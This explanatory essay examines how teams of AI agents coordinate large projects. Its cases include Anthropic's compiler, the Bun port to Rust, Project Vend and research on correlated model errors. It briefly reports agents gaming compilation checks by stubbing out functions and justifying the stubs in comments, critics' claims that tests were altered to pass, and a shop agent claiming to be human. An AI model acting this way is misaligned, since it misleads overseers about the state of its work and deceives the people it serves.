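Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, found that the best individual model did not also form the best team, which suggests that copies of a model don't always understand each other. They put teams of identical agents in a survival game where members must explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks need two or more agents to act at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job that another must finish within a short time.

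On the game's hardest setting, teams running on Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 per cent of the available reward for ordinary tasks and 17.5 per cent for coordinated ones. Teams running on GPT-5.4 did nearly as well at ordinary tasks, with 11.8 per cent, but earned only 4.2 per cent for coordinated ones. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, scored 22.1 per cent overall after using less than a twentieth of the available steps, which was more than any model's team scored.

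Communication contributed most to coordination, because agents had no other way to learn where the others were heading or when they would be ready. Teams that mixed different models made more progress on ordinary tasks but coordinated less well than teams of identical agents. Shared training may therefore make agents somewhat easier to work with.

Agents can also fail to share what they know even when sharing would not disadvantage them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* reports an experiment in which researchers told eight models to maximise their group's revenue. Teams running on OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while teams running on the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several of the more capable models held back information although they gained nothing by doing so. Small rewards for sharing improved these models' results. Explicit rules for communication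 roughly doubled the performance of models that had tried to cooperate but lacked the skill.

Shared weights alone are therefore not enough for Patel's prediction of almost no miscommunication to come true. A direct link between the copies' networks might transmit more than text does, but a model that doesn't pass on a useful fact in writing might not pass it on through that link either.

### Why human teams are different

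These experiments can't show that one human engineer would match a team. A team of copies of one AI model can make up for the effort of coordinating only through speed, checking or additional computing, whereas a second human specialist may bring twenty years of training that the first lacks. Even a badly coordinated group of specialists could therefore do work that none of its members could do alone.

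The results suggest that giving everyone the same knowledge would not remove the disadvantages of teamwork. The agents in the Minecraft tasks all knew how to play the whole game, yet dividing the work among them reduced their success. Human engineers who understood each other's fields perfectly would still have to agree who was doing what and keep track of what had changed. They would have some advantages over the agents, such as having months to learn each other's strengths and being able to recall old conversations that nobody had summarised.

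Human groups may also make better use of a known expert than AI teams do. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which groups of people reliably matched their best member once they knew who it was. They suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not test versions of their models without this training. If they are right, developers could improve AI teams by teaching agents when to defer, without giving any agent more knowledge.

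## How large AI-run projects are organised

In early 2026, a team of AI agents generated 140 million tokens while writing a compiler for Anthropic. That is enough to fill a million-token context window 140 times, so no single agent could have kept it all in view. Developers who run projects of this size have to split them among several agents or into a long series of sessions, and every split creates a handoff. AI systems therefore need much of the coordination that supporters of a single mind hope to avoid, although some of their handoffs take much less effort than those between people.

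### Four ways past the context window

Besides having an agent summarise its work or keep notes, developers can divide the work among several agents. They often combine these methods.

| Method | How it works | What the next agent may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | The agent continues from a condensed history | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Written notes | A new session starts from the last one's files | Anything the agent didn't think to write down |
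| Subagents | The main agent gives another agent a limited question or job and receives only the result | The reason for the request, or anything the subagent saw but didn't report |
| Managing agents | One agent divides up the project, starts other agents and combines their work | Discoveries by one agent that should change another's work |

Suppose an agent is changing how an online shop charges tax and needs to find where the program calculates it. Reading the code might take 200,000 tokens. If a subagent reads it and sends back a 200-token answer, the main agent has nearly all of those tokens left for its own work. But the subagent may also have found an older tax calculation that other parts of the shop still use. If it doesn't mention this because nobody asked, the main agent will leave the older calculation unchanged.

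Copies of one model can share more than their general knowledge. A developer can copy one agent's entire context window into another without losing anything, whereas an engineer can't give a colleague her memory of the past month. However, the copy also includes everything irrelevant in the original, and the two contexts diverge as soon as each agent takes its next step.

### Cognition's single-writer rule

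Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has published two accounts of which arrangements work. Both are a vendor's reports of its own experience, without controlled comparisons, but the change in the company's advice is informative.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, June 2025) advised developers not to have agents work in parallel. Yan imagined asking for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A lead agent asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The background comes back looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird doesn't move like the one in the game. The lead agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

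Showing both subagents the original request might prevent these misunderstandings. But the bird and the background could still have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is drawing. Yan explained that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws a bird also decides how thick the outlines are and how bright the colours are, and it may never report these choices. Yan recommended one agent that does everything in order. If the job grew too long, another model could condense the agent's history, though he warned that this was hard to get right.

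Yan also described how developers had split code editing between two models. In 2024, many large models were bad at editing code directly, so developers had them describe each change and had a smaller model make it. Slight ambiguities in the description often led the smaller model to make the wrong edit. By 2025, a single model more often decided on the change and made it.

Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported success with several agents, as long as only one writes the code. The others advise it. One reviews the code in a fresh context window, and another is a strong model that the writing agent can consult when it gets stuck. Consultation worked better when the adviser received a full copy of the writer's context and a broad question, such as what to do next. If the writer selected what to share, it could leave out something the adviser needed. Cognition's smaller model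 was poor at recognising when to ask for help, so consultation worked well only when both models were strong.

Devin can also manage a larger job by dividing it among child agents. Cognition found that the managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and assumed the child agents knew things they had never been told. Child agents didn't share discoveries that mattered to each other's work until Cognition worked on the problem.

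Yan still thinks large groups of agents writing in parallel are rarely useful. He treats the best-known counterexamples, including Anthropic's compiler, as special cases, because a simple test can show whether they succeeded.

### A compiler with no manager

Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler, which translates programs written in the language C. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini explains that he gave them no manager and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that tracked changes to the code made the later one choose another task. After finishing its task, an agent merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file.

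Each session began with an empty context window, so the agents also kept notes on their progress and failed approaches. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, and almost all of them began with notes from earlier sessions.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one without consulting the others. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it was effectively one large test, so every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

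Carlini got the agents past this problem by using GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault involved one of the selected files, and further tests could narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug. Like the clicking dials on Simon's safe, the tests gave feedback on part of the problem before the whole was solved. But some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, and finding them took a different kind of search.

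The agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler designer, was generally impressed. But the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off, and it still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on PC processors.

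Towards the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke parts of the compiler that had worked. Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He doesn't compare the team with a single agent working for longer, so it's unclear whether one agent would have broken less.

### Porting Bun to Rust

In May 2026, 64 agents broke the single-writer rule on a larger scale when they ported Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun was written mostly in another language, Zig, and suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many of which Rust can prevent automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

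Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of data and recorded it in a table. Every agent that translated code had to follow both documents. This partly answers Yan's objection to parallel writing, because it made many of the implicit decisions explicit before translation started. The existing program also showed what each part should do, which the team on a new project would have to work out.

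After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were interfering with each other's unfinished work, because they shared one copy of the code and some had used commands that affected all of it. Sumner banned those commands and later divided the agents among four copies, with 16 agents in each. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the translated code worked yet.

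Rust's compiler found about 16,000 errors, which then became the agents' task list. An automated process grouped the errors by module and divided them among the agents. In each group of four, one agent fixed errors, two checked the fixes for mistakes and one applied the corrections. Sumner ran about 50 similar automated processes, which Anthropic calls dynamic workflows.

Once the code compiled, the agents turned to Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. After the first run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files contained failures, and two days later 23 did. Willison (2026) considers it crucial that the tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, because the same tests could check both the old program and the new one. The agents could find their next job without a meeting, much as open-source developers coordinate by looking at the current state of a program.

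Sumner did an integrator's job. He had written the first version of Bun alone, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions. At one point, agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Few managers could change the habits of 64 people so quickly. But on both Bun and the compiler, a person had to notice that the agents were getting in each other's way and reorganise the work.

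The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a failed handoff between phases. The translated code set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but no later phase did. As a result, the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

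Most of the other faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's *assert* checks that something is true and always carries out any instruction inside the check. A similar check in Rust disappears from the released program, along with any instruction inside it, so one of Bun's web development tools sometimes stopped working. Claude probably had both facts in its weights, but, as in the experiments with two-hop questions, that didn't ensure it would connect them.

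Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that tests can replace so much human judgement. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many bugs in the old code to catch those in a million new lines. The 19 faults support him, since they evidently got past the tests. But tests are better at showing that two versions behave alike than at showing that either is free of bugs, and a port mainly needs to behave like the original. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* also reports critics' claims that some tests were altered to let the Rust version pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but this doesn't rule out that some were altered.

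Bun released the new version on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the port. Bun (2026) also lists many new features and more than 2,900 fixes, so the port was not the only reason for the wait. Piirainen, a user who complained about the delay in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, notes that more than 5,000 proposed changes to the code were still open. Agents can evidently write changes much faster than a project can handle them.

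### How much faster a team can go

Extra agents speed up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time. Computer engineers express this as *Amdahl's law*:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here *S* is the greatest possible speed-up, *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *s* is the number of workers. If 90 per cent of a job can run in parallel, five agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If only half can, five agents can finish it at most 1.7 times as fast, and even an unlimited number could only double the speed.

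*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents running on the same model. Each team wrote 20 short functions, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. In one experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave any chain of dependent functions to a single agent. In the other, the agents chose which functions to write.

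| Median result | Functions assigned in advance | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams gained most when the functions were independent, as Amdahl's law predicts. Self-organised teams were typically slower than a single agent. Their members overwrote each other's files and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the job of formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three, an example of the implicit decisions that worried Yan. In another run, 45 per cent of the replies achieved nothing, and some only congratulated a colleague. But self-organised teams lost less time to slow members, because a faster agent could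 take over unfinished work.

Coordination also cost money. When most functions depended on earlier ones, teams with assigned work were 13 per cent faster than one agent but used, on average, 5.8 times as many tokens.

Assigning work in advance was easy here because the researchers already knew every dependency. On a real project, someone has to discover them, which is a large part of the coordination. But the results may also overstate how well self-organised teams perform. Only these teams ran out of time, and the researchers repeated those runs and excluded any that still didn't finish.

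The people who supervise agents can limit a project's speed too. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review accounts for a tenth of the time a job takes, agents that did everything else instantly would make the job only ten times faster.

### Agents that run a business

A shop can't quickly test its prices by running a huge number of checks. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put one agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent managed the stock, set prices and tried to avoid bankruptcy, so the business relied on one system for all the knowledge it needed.

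The agent lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. A language model can easily explain why a shop shouldn't sell below cost, so the agent probably had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it when customers pressed for a bargain.

For the next phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added a hierarchy. An agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting goals and approving strategy for the shopkeeper and another agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but calls the results mixed and says that deep flaws in the agents' autonomy emerged on the way to profit. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points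 out that Anthropic introduced the new model, instructions, tools and roles together. It is therefore unclear whether the shop would have improved as much with a better shopkeeper and no manager.

By April 2026, Anthropic had moved on to a marketplace, again with real money and goods, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). IntuitionLabs reports that some models can build up substantial wealth over a simulated year in Vending-Bench, a test of running a business. These businesses last longer than most laboratory tasks, but they need little of the specialist knowledge that makes an engineering project hard to coordinate.

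Companies have been slower to let agents work across departments. In a survey published by Anthropic, which sells such agents, 57 per cent of organisations used them for work with several stages, but only 16 per cent used them for processes that spanned several teams.

### What a human team would have cost

Carlini thought the $20,000 spent on the compiler was a fraction of what it would have cost to write it himself, let alone with a team. Sumner put the computing for the Bun port at about $165,000 and estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Both comparisons are informed guesses by the people who ran the projects. The prices leave out their own time and, in Bun's case, all the work after the merge.

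Neither of the two software projects was compared with a human team given the same budget for the same job, and nor was Anthropic's shop. The software projects also stayed within computing, and each had a reliable standard to copy or check against. They show that agents can coordinate on a large scale when tests can settle most questions, but they can't show how much the agents gained from knowing many fields. A better test would give people and agents equal budgets to design something like a small satellite, and would include the cost of supervision on both sides.

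## What separate experts catch that one mind misses

A system that could design a satellite alone would also have to find its own mistakes. Supporters of the team view see this as the greatest weakness of a single mind. If it has misunderstood something, it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its work. Separate experts tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch what another missed.

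### Three people checking one design

Suppose three people check a design and each misses 10 per cent of its faults. Their errors are *independent* if one person's missing a fault doesn't make the others any more likely to miss it. In that case, the share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent, so one fault in 1,000 survives. If the three are identical, they all miss the same 10 per cent, and 100 faults survive, as many as with one checker.

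Real checkers fall somewhere in between, and their errors are *correlated*. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 faults involve something none of the three ever learned, and each person misses another 80 by chance. Each still misses 100, but together they miss only about 21, including those 20. A fourth checker with the same training would hardly help, because they would miss the same 20.

### The Quebec Bridge

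On 29 August 1907, a bridge collapsed during construction over the St Lawrence River near Quebec. According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, 75 workers died and only 11 of those on the span survived. The bridge had a main span of 549 metres and was the longest cantilever bridge anyone had attempted.

The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the lower chords, the members along the bottom of the structure that carried its compression. Peter Szlapka, who worked for the contractor, had designed them badly, and Theodore Cooper, the bridge company's consulting engineer, had approved the design. The commission blamed their errors of judgement and ruled out neglect, a wish to save money or a lack of ordinary professional knowledge.

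A second engineer had therefore checked the design, but nobody checked Cooper's work. In July 1903, the government's bridge engineer, R. C. Douglas, criticised the high stresses Cooper wanted to allow in the steel. Collingwood Schreiber, the chief engineer of the government's railway department, then planned to hire another expert to approve or correct every drawing. Cooper protested that this "puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept". The contractor also lobbied against the plan, and in August the government dropped it. Schreiber still formally had to approve the drawings, but his department treated Cooper's signature as sufficient. Douglas had no further authority over the project.

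Cooper was nearly 70 and rarely well enough to leave New York, and he never visited the bridge while workers were erecting the steel superstructure. The bridge company gave him no staff, so he did work a junior could have done and had no time to question the data and theories behind the design. Szlapka had to assume a weight for the bridge to begin designing it, as all designers must, but nobody revised the figure as the drawings progressed. The bridge turned out 10 per cent heavier than he had assumed, which raised the stresses by 7 per cent, according to Brady in *The Quebec Bridge Collapse*. The commission thought this error serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been strong. It concluded that Cooper's reputation had given everyone "a false feeling of security".

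According to Legion Magazine, an inspector at the site told Cooper in June 1907 that workers had needed jacks to line up some of the chords. Cooper replied, "It is not serious." In August the inspector reported bends at some of the joints. The commission found that nothing done after 27 August could have saved the bridge, but that better judgement might have saved the workers.

An independent reviewer might not have found the weakness in the chords. The commission admitted that engineers knew too little about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, and nobody had run the special tests the bridge required. But a reviewer who shared Douglas's doubts and had the power to require lower stresses would probably have made the contractor use more steel. The commission thought an entirely new problem always called for advice from several engineers, but it conceded that the best engineers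 of the time would have supported giving the responsibility to the most experienced man.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same problems. Software engineers encountered this with *N-version programming*, in which several people each write a program from the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote of the programs' results. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and attributes its limited use to cost. People have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

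Multi-version programming assumes that separately written versions of a program fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every program on a million test cases.

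Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and many of these shared faults came from misunderstanding the problem. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

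Extra versions would still have helped a great deal. About four fifths of the failures happened on tests that every other program passed, so two correct programs would have outvoted the faulty one. But one poor program accounted for half of all the failures, so this share might be different in another group. The programs were also all versions of one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not apply to other programs. They later defended the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and complained that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their experiment.

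### When a mixed group beats the best

Different minds might find better solutions as well as more mistakes. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". They imagined problem solvers who each try to improve a design and then pass it on. Suppose four designs, A to D, score from 1 to 4, and two solvers can each make certain improvements.

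| Starting design | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Both reach, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 1) | C | B | D |
| B (score 2) | D | B | D |
| C (score 3) | C | D | D |
| D (score 4) | D | D | D |
| **Average final score** | **3.5** | **3.0** | **4.0** |

Solver 1 does better on average than solver 2, but two copies of solver 1 still average 3.5 because both get stuck at C. Replacing one copy with solver 2 raises the average to 4.

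Hong and Page assumed that all solvers agree on which designs are better and never make a design worse. They also assumed that no solver always finds the best design alone, that one solver is better on average than all the others, and that every design except the best can be improved by at least one kind of solver. Under these conditions, a large enough random group beats an equally large group of the best individuals if both come from a big enough pool. Such a pool contains so many copies of the best solver that they fill the whole "best" group, and they all get stuck on the same designs. The random group contains every kind of solver, so some member can always improve the design until it is the best.

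In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem contained an error and was trivial once corrected. The theorem's assumptions already guarantee that a group with every kind of solver will reach the best design, and that copies of one solver sometimes won't. She considered it a misuse of mathematics to draw conclusions about human diversity from the theorem.

Her criticism is strong for human teams, because a team of the best engineers isn't a team of clones. A team of agents running on one model is much closer to being one, so the theorem fits AI better than the human groups to which people usually apply it. But the theorem also assumes that solvers hand over their work without losing anything and always recognise an improvement, which the agents that compromised with weaker teammates evidently did not do.

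### How often language models share mistakes

Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap in their errors, but by less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

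More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade another's, the mistakes both models made counted as correct.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models will share more errors than random picking would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answers. It also estimated how alike two models were by compressing their writing together, since texts with similar patterns take up less space. It measured shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, the most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the least similar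 0.09, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess but didn't eliminate it.

Combining many models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same answer.

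*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even stronger overlap in forecasts of 568 events. The correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini averaged 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as having

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, leaving aside any bias they share. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research and some events surprise everyone. Engineers who trained together might also overlap more than forecasters do.

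### A reviewer that starts from nothing

These results make it surprising that a model can usefully review its own work. Cognition has one agent review the code that another writes, and Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per code change, about 58 per cent of them severe, such as logic errors or security flaws. The review works best when the reviewer shares no context with the agent that wrote the code.

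Yan gives two reasons. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question something the writer accepted because the user asked for it. It is also less likely to overlook details than a writer whose context window has filled over hours with instructions, files and abandoned ideas.

These are the company's own figures, and Yan doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer missed or how many of its warnings were false. The isolated reviewer evidently raises some warnings that don't apply, since the writing agent has to filter them using its information about what the user wants.

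A small controlled test found less benefit. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. A model then reviewed each piece, either in the session that had produced it or in a new one. Each method's score combined the share of errors it found with the share of its warnings that were right. Review in a new session scored 28.6 per cent, a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which another round of review made the results worse and raised the number of false alarms by 62 per cent.

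The two accounts may be compatible. A fresh start should help more after hours of coding than after a short document, because more clutter has built up. Cognition's agents also fix the code between rounds, so each round has something new to review.

### Where a copy is enough

Yan expects agents running on one model to share fewer biases than a person who does both jobs. He reasons that any common bias must come from the model's training, which he assumes is good. The evidence on shared errors gives reason to doubt this, since better models' errors overlapped more.

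Whether a fresh copy can replace a different mind depends on what caused the mistake. At Quebec, a copy of Cooper with time to spare could have added up the weights on the drawings and found that the original estimate was too low. But it would probably have defended the high stresses, because it would have shared his judgement. Douglas, who judged differently, objected to them. Neither man could have worked out from existing knowledge exactly how such large columns would behave, so the engineers needed tests as well as a second opinion.

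Fresh copies of a language model should likewise be good at finding forgotten requirements, outdated figures and files in the wrong units. They are much less likely to notice a false belief that they all learned in training. A model from another company has a better chance, though judging by the measurements, it will often share the belief. Specialists with practical experience may know something that the models' training data left out, and the result of a physical test doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

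The reviewer also needs enough authority to stop the work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for analysing financial data in which the agents that write code and the agents that criticise it run on different companies' models. A critic can veto a result, not just vote against it. In one case, critics rejected data taken from invoices because required details, such as invoice numbers, were missing, and the writing agents had to try again up to four times. By the developers' own figures, the system catches over 90 per cent of errors before users see them and adds about 39 per cent in overhead. The developers don't separate the effect of using different models from that of the veto.

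One agent could still make all the design decisions under such an arrangement, much as Cognition lets only one agent write the code. That would preserve most of the advantage of a single integrator. But the project would again have to spend effort on handoffs, because each reviewer would need to learn enough about the design to challenge it.
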